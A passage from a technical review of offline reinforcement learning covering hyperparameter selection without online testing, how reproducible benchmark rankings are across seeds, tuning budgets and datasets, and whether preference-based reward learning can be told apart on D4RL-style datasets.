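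If *Q*_j is correct, the difference is exactly the error of *Q*_i, so the product picks out the places where *Q*_i is wrong. In the example with states S, A and B, the wrong critic scores 242 against the correct one, and the correct critic scores 0 against the wrong one. The squared TD error had ranked the wrong critic higher. The full method also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, so that a very bad rival can't make a good candidate look poor. It then chooses the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

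The table gives the average error in the estimated policy value with each selector. The Hopper errors are in units of return. DeepOPE is a set of policies to be evaluated on D4RL data, here in 220 cases with 60 FQE candidates each. Its errors are fractions of the difference in value between the worst and best policies in each environment.

| Selector | Hopper, main | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, learned models | DeepOPE |
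|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Differences, importance-weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

The tournaments clearly beat the squared TD error. On DeepOPE, however, they perform almost equally and all do badly in absolute terms. Someone who knew the range and always guessed its midpoint would never be off by more than 0.5, but the best selector is off by 0.587 on average. This may be due to the 60 candidates, since no selector can do better than the best of them. Large errors can also preserve the ranking of policies if they are all in the same direction. But a hospital that wants to know whether a new policy is better than its current practice needs the policy's value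 as well as the ranking.

The unweighted version partly ends the regress, because its one constant, the size of the penalty, comes from the theory. Its guarantee needs a condition on how the policy's behaviour relates to the data, which holds automatically when the policy collected the data but can fail when another policy did, as is usual offline. The weighted version doesn't need this condition, but it adds three settings: a cap on the weights, a threshold for discarding uneven ones, and a temperature that flattens the rest. In tests where a known share of the recordings followed the target policy, a temperature of 5 was better for HalfCheetah, and 2 was better for Hopper and Walker2d with larger samples. A user without the true values wouldn't know which temperature to choose.

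### TOReL

Fellows and colleagues build on the learned model instead, because they can check its accuracy on recorded data. Their procedure, TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning), trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, then works in two stages.

TOReL's first stage tunes the models using the posterior information loss. For the type of model it uses, this loss is the sum of the squared prediction error and the disagreement within the ensemble, both scaled by the noise. The goal is a small sum in which the two parts are about equal. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the ensemble's predictions are wrong even though its models largely agree.

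In the second stage, TOReL trains a policy with each configuration of the offline RL algorithm, runs it in the models and takes the median predicted return. It then selects the configuration with the highest median. The predicted returns don't have to be accurate, as long as they rise and fall with the true returns.

A theorem connects the first stage to performance. If *R*_max is the largest possible regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best policy, and *I* is the largest information loss over all policies, then

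$$\text{regret}\le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-e^{-I/(1-\gamma)}}$$

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is below *R*_max only when *I* is below about 0.003, so the bound is uninformative for most imperfect models. It also applies to a policy optimised for the whole ensemble, not to one trained with IQL or ReBRAC. The theory averages the prediction error over the states and actions a policy would encounter, while TOReL measures it on the recorded ones. Where the encountered and recorded data differ a lot, the ensemble's disagreement should rise and serve as a warning, but the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction.

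The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Fellows and colleagues trained IQL and ReBRAC on five D4RL datasets, using the hyperparameter ranges from the Clean Slate protocol. They then selected configurations with each of five methods: TOReL, FQE, DualDICE, a doubly robust estimator and importance sampling. On every dataset, the configuration selected with TOReL did at least as well as the best one selected with the other four methods. TOReL's predicted returns correlated strongly and statistically significantly with the true returns in 6 of the 10 combinations of algorithm and dataset, compared with 4 for FQE, 1 each for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, and none for DualDICE.

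Six against four is a narrow lead, and the comparison has no error bars because it already took about 2,000 runs. The rival estimators used published settings that, according to Fellows and colleagues, came from online tuning. Those settings may have helped the estimators, or hurt them if they suited other policies. Over a larger set of 28 tuning tasks, TOReL's predictions correlated strongly with the truth in 18. In the other 10, they would have been a much weaker guide, and a user would have had no certain way to know that.

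Fellows and colleagues also measured how many samples the online bandit needed to match TOReL's choice of hyperparameters for ReBRAC. It needed 16,000 on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on a hammering task. On Walker2d it didn't catch up within the budget. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if a sample is one step, 16,000 samples is only 16 episodes, which a robotics lab might manage in an afternoon. TOReL needs no online samples, so it can still help a user who can't run any episodes.

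A companion method called SOReL trains the policy on the same ensemble, which can then also predict the policy's return. The average error of these predictions was 120 on HalfCheetah, against 470 for FQE, and 70 on Hopper, against 550. Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour, which logs from a working system rarely do. The HalfCheetah average also leaves out the small datasets on which the diagnostic had usefully flagged the models as unreliable.

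### Tuning an agent that will keep learning

Wang and colleagues instead use a learned model for an agent that will learn online after deployment. The recorded data are needed only to choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. This should be easier, since the agent can correct a poor start.

The calibration model simulates the environment by looking up recorded outcomes. When the agent takes an action, the model finds the three most similar recorded states, picks one with a preference for the closest, and returns the reward and next state that followed it. Every state the agent sees comes from the data, so the simulation can't drift into unrealistic states, even over thousands of steps. Similarity depends on how quickly one state leads to another, so two points on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. If no similar state was recorded with the chosen action, the episode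 ends with the lowest return in the data.

On two small control problems, Acrobot and Puddle World, 5,000 recorded transitions were enough to select the same hyperparameters as a full search in the real environment, and as few as 500 still worked. Tuning with neural-network models often produced poor choices. A fixed policy learned from the same data generally did worse than an online learner with random hyperparameters, so data too limited for learning a good policy can still be enough for tuning a learner.

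The method failed on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole. Recordings from a skilled controller contain almost no falls, so the pole never fell in the model and nearly every configuration looked excellent. Recordings of random behaviour worked better but still gave only fair results. This is a problem for industrial users, whose logs mostly come from competent operators.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, applied calibration models at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. Their agent predicts sensor readings such as membrane pressure and takes no actions. With a week of data, the lookup models generally ranked learning rates in the right order. Neural network simulations tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps and ranked them poorly.

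Coblin and colleagues could check the rankings by replaying held-out recordings to the agent, because a prediction doesn't change what the plant does next. If the agent controlled the pumps, this check would no longer work, as in the rest of offline RL. Changes over time were a problem even for prediction. When an agent trained on earlier data had to adapt to April, May or July 2023, the calibration model ranked moderate learning rates highest for all three periods, although the best rate differed between them.

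### Holding buses in Chengdu

Buses that leave a terminal at even intervals tend to bunch up because a late bus meets more waiting passengers and falls further behind. Operators counter this by briefly holding a bus at a stop. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, use GPS logs to learn when to hold a bus, and choose hyperparameters by following the critic's value during training.

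The logs contain no holds, so Shen and colleagues infer them. If a bus took longer than average to reach the next stop, they treat the delay as if the driver had held the bus on purpose. With an average of 100 seconds, a trip of 130 seconds might count as a 30-second hold. A scaling factor, which is another hyperparameter, converts the delay into holding time.

Choosing hyperparameters by the critic's value is risky here because training maximises the critic with no term that keeps the policy close to the data. D4PG trains its policies the same way, and Paine and colleagues found those policies the hardest to rank. However, the problem is much smaller than controlling a humanoid, which favours the method. Each bus observes the stop it is leaving and its distances to the buses ahead and behind, and random traffic produces delays of many sizes.

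Shen and colleagues could test the finished policies only in a simulator of route 34, a loop with 43 stops. They fitted the simulator's travel times to the GPS data. They had no records of where passengers got on and off, so they used an earlier paper's figures for the shares of passengers travelling between stops. In this simulator, the offline policy performed about as well as one that had learned online, and sometimes better.

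The 50 two-hour episodes used for training also came from the simulator. The test therefore shows that the approach can work when the logs and the test follow the same rules. It doesn't show whether a delay in real traffic has the same effect as a deliberate hold, or whether the critic would pick a good policy from the route's own logs. A transit agency would have to hold real buses to find out. A bad choice would make passengers wait somewhat longer, so the agency could reasonably try its two or three highest-ranked policies for a morning each.

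## Whether rankings survive more tuning, new seeds and other datasets

The three views differ on who may use the test environment and how often, but all of them depend on comparisons that have the same outcome when someone else repeats them. Researchers had reasons to doubt that comparisons were this repeatable before offline RL had its own benchmarks, and the early doubts were mostly about seeds.

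### Seeds, unstable policies and implementation details

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the online algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016), as if they had come from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will look extreme, so the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep RL paper Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

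The choice of implementation also mattered. With the same network sizes, three published implementations of another online algorithm, DDPG, averaged returns of 5,579, 2,845 and 850 on HalfCheetah. A new method with a return of 3,000 would score above two of them and far below the third.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied comparisons that average over many tasks, using Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an online algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most papers reported three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median over games, varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs to stabilize.

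They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Take eight game scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0. The mean is 1.04, mostly because of the 5.0. The median is 0.5 and depends only on the two middle scores. The IQM is 0.55, the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The IQM varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another. Another summary, the optimality gap, is the average shortfall from a target score, so lower is better. With a target of 1, it is 0.46 here.

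Scoring rules also changed how methods ranked. CURL's published results used a maximum over test scores, which put the algorithm ahead of an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

Offline training adds another source of instability. Fujimoto and Gu compared each finished policy's worst test episode with its average over ten. Policies trained online with TD3 barely varied, while those from every offline algorithm varied a lot, including their own TD3+BC. The offline algorithms' scores also swung widely over the last ten tests of training. TD3+BC always picks the same action in the same state, so random actions can't explain its variation. Seeds also mattered, but more for some methods than others. On the medium-expert Hopper data, Fisher-BRC averaged 90.6 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 43.3, while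 TD3+BC averaged 112.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Fujimoto and Gu also removed the implementation changes that CQL and Fisher-BRC make to the underlying online algorithm, and scores dropped sharply on many tasks. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which tests 20 implementation choices, such as how to initialise the networks and whether to rescale rewards. They tested these choices on CQL, CRR and IQL, using nine D4RL locomotion datasets and three seeds.

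Better implementation choices raised CRR's total score over the nine datasets from 525.2 to 702.3, above IQL's 692.4. The lead is only about one point per dataset, and Kang and colleagues selected the choices using the same datasets they reported scores on. The result is therefore stronger evidence that earlier comparisons underrated CRR than that CRR beats IQL. IQL was also sensitive to implementation choices, and any one of five changes lowered its total by 14% to 17%. One of those changes was turning off reward rescaling. IQL needs rescaling, but it lowers the scores of CQL and CRR by 8% to 9%, so using the same implementation choices for every method doesn't make a comparison fair.

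### The JumpStart study

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) varied hyperparameters, seeds and datasets in a single study. They used almost a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets come from continuous-control tasks, such as walking, mazes and moving a robot hand, and half from Atari games. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they ran about 200 trials, each with a different configuration.

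The algorithms include plain behaviour cloning and BCP, a version of it that first discards the recordings with the lowest returns. BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC learn value functions. Decision Transformer (DT) predicts the actions that would lead to a desired return. The other three, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation methods from robotics that predict short sequences of actions. Only plain cloning, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT ran on Atari.

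Omi and colleagues ran each final policy for 100 episodes. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the average return of the recordings scores 1, which means a policy that perfectly copies mediocre recordings still scores 1. They scored each algorithm on a dataset by averaging the results of its best quarter of configurations.

To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which counts pairs. For *n* algorithms there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If two rankings put *C* of them in the same order and *D* in opposite orders, then

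$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a full search ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D, and a smaller search ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs agree and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the smaller search had ranked them B, D, A, C, three pairs would agree and three would be reversed, so τ would be 0. Identical rankings give 1, and fully reversed rankings give −1.

### Scores level off before rankings do

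On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Agreement with the final ranking rose more slowly, so the order of the algorithms was still changing when their scores had nearly stopped improving. On Atari, by contrast, the order was mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

A fairly short random search is likely to find a good configuration. The chance that 25 random draws all miss the best tenth of configurations is 0.9²⁵, or 7%, and for 50 draws it is 0.5%. A ranking also depends on the gaps between algorithms, many of which are tiny. On 28 of the continuous datasets, which cover walking robots and other simple simulated bodies, seven of the ten algorithms have an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, so a late gain of 0.02 can move an algorithm past most of the others.

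Some of this instability therefore has little practical importance. Kendall's τ counts a swap between algorithms scoring 1.02 and 1.03 as heavily as one between algorithms scoring 0.2 and 0.9, but a user who picked the wrong one of those seven algorithms would lose almost no performance. The choice matters much more on the ant mazes, where behaviour cloning has an IQM of 0.22 and ACT has 0.88.

The curves also can't show whether 200 trials are enough. Omi and colleagues compare each smaller search with the full one, so agreement has to reach 1 at 200 trials. Testing whether the final ranking is stable would take a second full search.

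Tuning reversed the ranking of one well-known pair, BCQ and IQL. Omi and colleagues first ran the original code of five methods with the developers' recommended hyperparameters, or with those for the most similar published dataset. BCQ ranked above IQL over 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both the IQM and the optimality gap. Tuning may not account for all of the reversal, because the tuned policies came from different code, the library that *d3rlpy* (2021) introduced.

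Rankings can also reverse at very small budgets, as in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's Hopper table. Tarasov and colleagues report similar figures for the medium Hopper data. A user who tests one randomly chosen policy can expect a score of 39.8 from TD3+BC and 59.0 from IQL, but with three policies, TD3+BC leads by 66.5 to 63.1.

Even 25 trials would be far too many for some users. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on four tasks with a real robot arm. It started from default hyperparameters and allowed each method five trained policies over three rounds of tuning. Some methods still hadn't converged when the trials ran out. Each test took 12 attempts at the task, so 50 trials for every method and task would have required 9,600 attempts, compared with about 6,500 recorded in the whole project, including data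 collection.

### Why cloning did better

Behaviour cloning ranked much higher in JumpStart than in earlier comparisons. On Atari, BCP had the highest IQM (0.99), followed by plain cloning (0.95), CQL (0.91), DT (0.84) and BCQ (0.05), though the first three are too close to separate given their uncertainty. On the continuous tasks, the cloning methods finished near the middle, whereas plain cloning is at or near the bottom of CORL's tables.

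Omi and colleagues credit tuning for this, but the data could explain as much of it. Each of their Atari datasets comes from a single expert policy, and each of the 28 walking-robot and similar datasets comes from a single policy at one stage of training. Such data contains little bad behaviour for a cloning method to copy, and a perfect copy scores 1 by definition. Plain cloning does badly on D4RL's several mixed datasets. On the medium-expert Hopper data, Kang and colleagues report that it scores 55.4, while cloning only the best tenth of the recordings scores 102.1. Datasets with uniformly good behaviour are also a poor test of whether a method uses rewards at all, because even a wrong reward can then produce a good policy.

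### Why extra seeds cannot repair a thin search

Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a method does on average over its range of hyperparameters. Configurations differ with a standard deviation of σ_c, and seeds with a standard deviation of σ_s. With *k* random configurations and *n* seeds for each, the standard error is

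$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{kn}}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. If σ_c is 15 points and σ_s is 5, the results are as follows.

| Configurations | Seeds for each | Training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 2.5 |

If a researcher tests only two configurations, a thousand seeds would measure those two almost perfectly, but the researcher would still know nothing about the others. If the goal is to find the best configuration, two random draws have an 81% chance of both missing the best tenth, however many seeds are run.

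The 92% figure depends on how widely Omi and colleagues searched. Their learning rates span a factor of 1,000, and their discount factors go as low as 0.9. A researcher who stayed close to published defaults would see less variation between configurations, so seeds would account for a larger share of the total variation.

Seeds matter once the search has found good configurations. Within the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much between seeds as between configurations. A comparison of two well-tuned methods with three seeds each can therefore still have the problem that Henderson and colleagues found.

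Omi and colleagues tested whether lucky runs had affected their own ranking. For each pair, they retrained the configuration at the 95th percentile with five seeds. The IQMs and optimality gaps were nearly the same as before. Kendall's τ between the old and new continuous-control rankings was 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap, which means that about 3% and 8% of pairs in the ranking changed order. Lucky runs therefore had little effect on the overall ranking, although the new runs still used configurations selected with the simulator.

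### Which datasets are in the benchmark

ACT ranks first on the full set of 57 continuous datasets. To see how often a smaller benchmark would have a different winner, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. They counted a subset as having a different winner only if a single algorithm other than ACT ranked first on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
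|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate is about 10%. These rates probably understate the problem for new tasks, because a subset of 20 datasets makes up a third of the full benchmark it is compared with.

Deliberate choice of datasets is a bigger danger than chance. Among the random subsets, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 10 datasets on which DT clearly wins and a subset of 12 on which BCQ does. Published comparisons often use about that many datasets, so readers would have no reason to suspect either selection.

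Rankings can also depend on the choice of tasks outside reinforcement learning. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 55 language models on every combination of four of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Six different models came first across the 70 combinations.

Differences between whole benchmarks can be even larger. Kang and colleagues tested the same algorithms on D4RL and on six tasks from RL Unplugged, whose datasets are sampled from everything an online learner recorded while it improved. On D4RL's walking robots, SAC, an online algorithm with no constraint keeping it close to the data, scored a total of 91.1, against 717.9 for their improved version of CQL. On RL Unplugged, SAC did better, with a total return of 3,090 against 2,077. The RL Unplugged data include many bad actions and their results, which probably lets SAC correct its overestimates,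 while CQL's conservatism limits its performance.

Omi and colleagues then grouped their continuous datasets by how the behaviour had been produced.

| Source of the data | Datasets | Best algorithm | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained by RL | 32 | IQL (by IQM) | Walking robots and similar bodies, robot hand |
| Scripted controller | 8 | BCQ | Mazes with a rolling ball |
| Humans | 7 | ACT | Robot hand, kitchen |
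| RL and a planner together | 6 | ACT | Ant mazes |
| Partly or wholly cloned policies | 4 | DT | Robot hand |

Rankings hardly carried over from one group to another. Kendall's τ averaged 0.17, meaning only about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. Small groups give noisy rankings, but random groups of the same sizes agreed better, with a τ of 0.26.

The last column shows that every scripted dataset uses a ball maze and every dataset from RL and a planner uses an ant maze, so a different ranking could come from the task as easily as from the source. The robot hand allows a cleaner comparison, because each of its four tasks has human, cloned and expert data. When the hand has to open a door, DT scores 1.23 and ACT 0.06 with cloned data. With human data, DT scores 0.04 and ACT 0.52, and with expert data both score 1.04. The source clearly makes a large difference on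 this one task.

If rankings depend on visible features of the data, those features should help in choosing an algorithm. Omi and colleagues trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to recommend three algorithms for a new dataset. Its inputs included the data's source, episode length and the spread of returns. They tested it on environments left out of training. The three recommended algorithms included the best one on 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the three algorithms with the highest overall averages. The best of the recommended three scored 0.03 below the true winner on average, compared with 0.09 for the best of the other three. A user would still have to find out which of the three recommended algorithms is best.

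### The price of not tuning on the target

These rankings are all for users who can tune on the dataset in question. Omi and colleagues also measured how much performance users lose when they can't, using six algorithms: plain cloning, BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC.

They built new default configurations from their earlier searches. For each algorithm, they took the best tenth of trials on every dataset in a training group and pooled them. The default for each numerical hyperparameter was the median of the pooled values, and the default for each of the others was the most common choice. They tested these transferred defaults on 25 environments, in five rounds that each left five environments out of the training group.

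| Configuration | Trials on the target | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults of the d3rlpy library | None | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | None | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning | About 200 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults recover half of the gain from full tuning without requiring the user to run a policy in the target environment. They still depend on simulators, but only those for other tasks. Tarasov and Katzschmann hoped their shared recipe for ReBRAC-v2 would do this.

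The 0.93, by contrast, depends on returns from the target's own simulator. It is the average of the best quarter of configurations, which Omi and colleagues could identify only by running all the policies. A hospital with the same 200 policies and no simulator wouldn't know which 50 to choose from. It could use fitted Q evaluation or another offline rule, but Omi and colleagues didn't test how close such a rule would come to 0.93, or whether it would beat the 0.70.

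The 0.70 may also be somewhat optimistic for a completely new problem. Omi and colleagues count each dataset as a separate environment elsewhere in the study. If they did so here, the test could have included the expert Hopper data while the medium Hopper data helped to set the defaults.

Part of the improvement comes from how poor the library's defaults are. Omi and colleagues estimated, for each dataset and hyperparameter, a region that contains 80% of the good values. Depending on the algorithm, the transferred defaults fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, and the library's defaults did so 33% to 63% of the time. A value drawn at random from the search range would fall inside it 52% to 63% of the time, so some of the library's defaults were worse than a random choice.

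The remaining gap is hard to close with fixed defaults because the most influential hyperparameter differs between datasets. For ACT it is usually the learning rate, but on five datasets it is the number of actions the robot carries out before it plans again. For ReBRAC, the most influential hyperparameter overall is the regularisation coefficient in the policy's loss, which had no single best value in ReBRAC-v2 either.

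### Scores copied from other papers

Rerunning every baseline takes a lot of computation, so researchers often copy scores from earlier papers. These comparisons are unreliable when the dataset has changed. D4RL's locomotion datasets exist in versions v0, v1 and v2, and papers don't always name the one they used. According to *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022), the original Decision Transformer paper appears to have compared its own v2 results with v0 scores for other methods. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same mismatch and warns that the results may not be comparable.

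The next table gives an idea of how much the version can matter. The v0 scores come from Fujimoto and Gu and the v2 scores from Kang and colleagues, all on medium data.

| Robot | Cloning, v0 | Cloning, v2 | TD3+BC, v0 | TD3+BC, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Hopper | 30.0 | 56.8 | 99.5 | 54.7 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 69.5 | 79.7 | 76.3 |

On Hopper, TD3+BC scores almost 70 points higher than cloning on v0 but two points lower on v2. A new method that scored 70 on v2 would look 30 points worse than TD3+BC if compared with its v0 score, and 15 points better if compared with its v2 score. The two teams also used different code and slightly different scoring rules, so the dataset version may not explain the whole change. But when the d3rlpy developers reran TD3+BC on the v0 Hopper data with their own code, they got 95.9, close to the original 99.5.

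Copying published scores can also preserve a result that others can't reproduce. CQL's published scores on six ant mazes add up to 303.6. Kang and colleagues followed the official code and settings, also searched over hyperparameters, and got a total of 89.0. CQL would rank second to IQL among the methods they tested if they had used the published total, but their own total puts it below behaviour cloning, which scored 98.5.

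Newer benchmarks haven't removed the problem. Younis and colleagues warn that scores on Minari's ball mazes aren't comparable with published scores on D4RL's, because the task and the reference returns differ. Scores also vary between papers that use the same Minari dataset. On the large ball maze, all six methods that Younis and colleagues ran scored at least 36.9 out of 100. In JumpStart, by Omi and colleagues, IQL scores 0.025 on that dataset, which would be 2.5 on the same scale. Younis and colleagues use stored reference returns and report the best checkpoint, while Omi and colleagues measure against the average recording and report the last checkpoint.

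Omi and colleagues advise against copying a number unless details such as the environment version, scaling, checkpoint rule and evaluation budget are known to match. They released all their trained policies, so other researchers can rerun a baseline under a new protocol without retraining it.

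## Preference-based methods and datasets on which any reward works

The comparisons so far involve methods that learn from the true reward. Preference-based methods infer the reward from people's judgements, which gives researchers more settings to tune and more ways to use information that a real user wouldn't have. Their scores are also hard to interpret because, on several popular datasets, a policy does well even when it is trained on the wrong reward.

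### Two kinds of access

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward network to comparisons, then run offline RL on the predicted rewards, and both stages need tuning.

A researcher who tunes these settings by their true returns in a simulator uses both the environment, as in the rest of offline RL, and the true reward, which the simulator needs to calculate the score. The method is supposed to do without either. A real user may have one but not the other. A robotics lab can run trial policies but may have no formula for how neatly a towel is folded. A hospital may have a clear measure of success, such as survival, but can't run trial policies.

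Tuning can reveal far more about the true reward than the method receives. Suppose a method learns from 500 comparisons. A researcher who tests 16 configurations with four seeds each, for 50 episodes per policy, sees 3,200 true returns. A lab could avoid using the true reward by asking people to compare videos of the finished policies and adding those comparisons to the 500, but it would still have to run the policies in the environment.

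Benchmarks also use the true reward to answer the comparisons, usually by replacing the person with a program that prefers whichever segment has the higher true return. This is legitimate because a real user would supply the answers, though less consistently than a program.

### Training without a reward

Shin and colleagues tested whether D4RL's datasets could be used to show that a method had learned a good reward. They replaced every recorded reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies on the modified data. They tried four offline RL algorithms and reported detailed results for one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three seeds.

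AWR is a form of behaviour cloning that gives each recorded action a weight:

$$w=e^{(R-V(s))/\beta}$$

Here *R* is the return that followed the action, *V*(*s*) is the typical return from state *s*, and β sets how strongly the weights favour good outcomes. If all rewards are zero, *R* and *V* are zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes plain behaviour cloning.

A constant reward can still carry information if some episodes end early. Suppose every step earns 1, and from a certain state one recording continues for 300 steps and another for 100. The typical return is 200, so with β = 100 the weights are 2.7 and 0.37. AWR weights the longer recording about seven times as heavily, even though good and bad steps earn the same reward. For a robot that has to stay upright, the longer recording is usually better.

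The table gives average returns for eight of the 17 datasets. The last column is the loss from using an uninformative reward.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball maze, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Ball maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
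| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues calculate the loss by taking the gap between the true reward's return and the best of the other three columns, then dividing it by the gap between the true reward's return and the worst of the three. On the medium HalfCheetah data, this is 111.6 / 4,381.8, or 2.5%. They set the threshold at 20% and kept five datasets: the two mazes, merging traffic, random HalfCheetah and one of three kitchen datasets. The random HalfCheetah dataset is right at the threshold. On the kitchen dataset, the true reward and the zero reward both score 0.3 to one decimal place,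 so only the mazes and the traffic task clearly pass.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about the datasets. A return of 467.8 on the expert HalfCheetah data is a normalised score of only 6, where a competent imitator scores above 90. AWR failed on this dataset even with the true reward, so it is unsurprising that a constant reward did equally well. The medium HalfCheetah data are better evidence, because the true reward gives a normalised score of 35.2 and the constant reward 34.3, both reasonable for recordings of that quality.

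These baselines change what a preference method's score means. In the next table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The learned reward comes from OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method, which collects preferences on the pairs where several reward networks disagree most. The constant-reward scores are calculated from the returns above.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward |
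|---|---|---|
| Ball maze, U-shaped | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Ball maze, medium | −15.9 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97.5 | 103.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 108.0 | 98.4 |

A constant reward scores 108 on Hopper, so a score of 98.4 there is not evidence of near-perfect reward learning. In the mazes, the reward network clearly learned something from the comparisons.

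Even on the selected datasets, three seeds leave the order of methods uncertain. On the kitchen task, Shin and colleagues compared asking the questions expected to be most informative with asking about disagreements. The first method had a higher mean score (158.8 to 105.0) but a lower interquartile mean (102.8 to 138.5).

### Tasks that need a reward

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks in which the recordings don't favour the desired behaviour. In one maze, the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding a region the user dislikes. In an open maze, it has to circle in a chosen direction or trace a shape such as a Z, learning only from recordings of trips between random points.

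The most convincing of these tasks use a cart with a pole attached. The dataset contains 1,000 episodes of random behaviour, each exactly 200 steps long, so episode length provides no information about the desired behaviour. Depending on the task, the method has to learn from this same data to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it anticlockwise.

| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
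|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

Using one dataset for opposite goals, such as spinning in each direction, is a strong test of reward learning because a policy trained without regard to the reward could not do well at both. The test also doesn't require an arbitrary threshold.

### The survival instinct

AWR's weights explain why a zero reward can match cloning, but not why a policy trained on a wrong reward can do much better than cloning, or even outperform one trained on the true reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found such cases and proposed a two-part explanation.

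The first part is pessimism: offline RL algorithms often assume that unrecorded actions turn out badly. The learner therefore has a reason to stay within the recorded situations, not just for one step but for the rest of the episode. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\ \text{not in the data}\}\Big]\le 0$$

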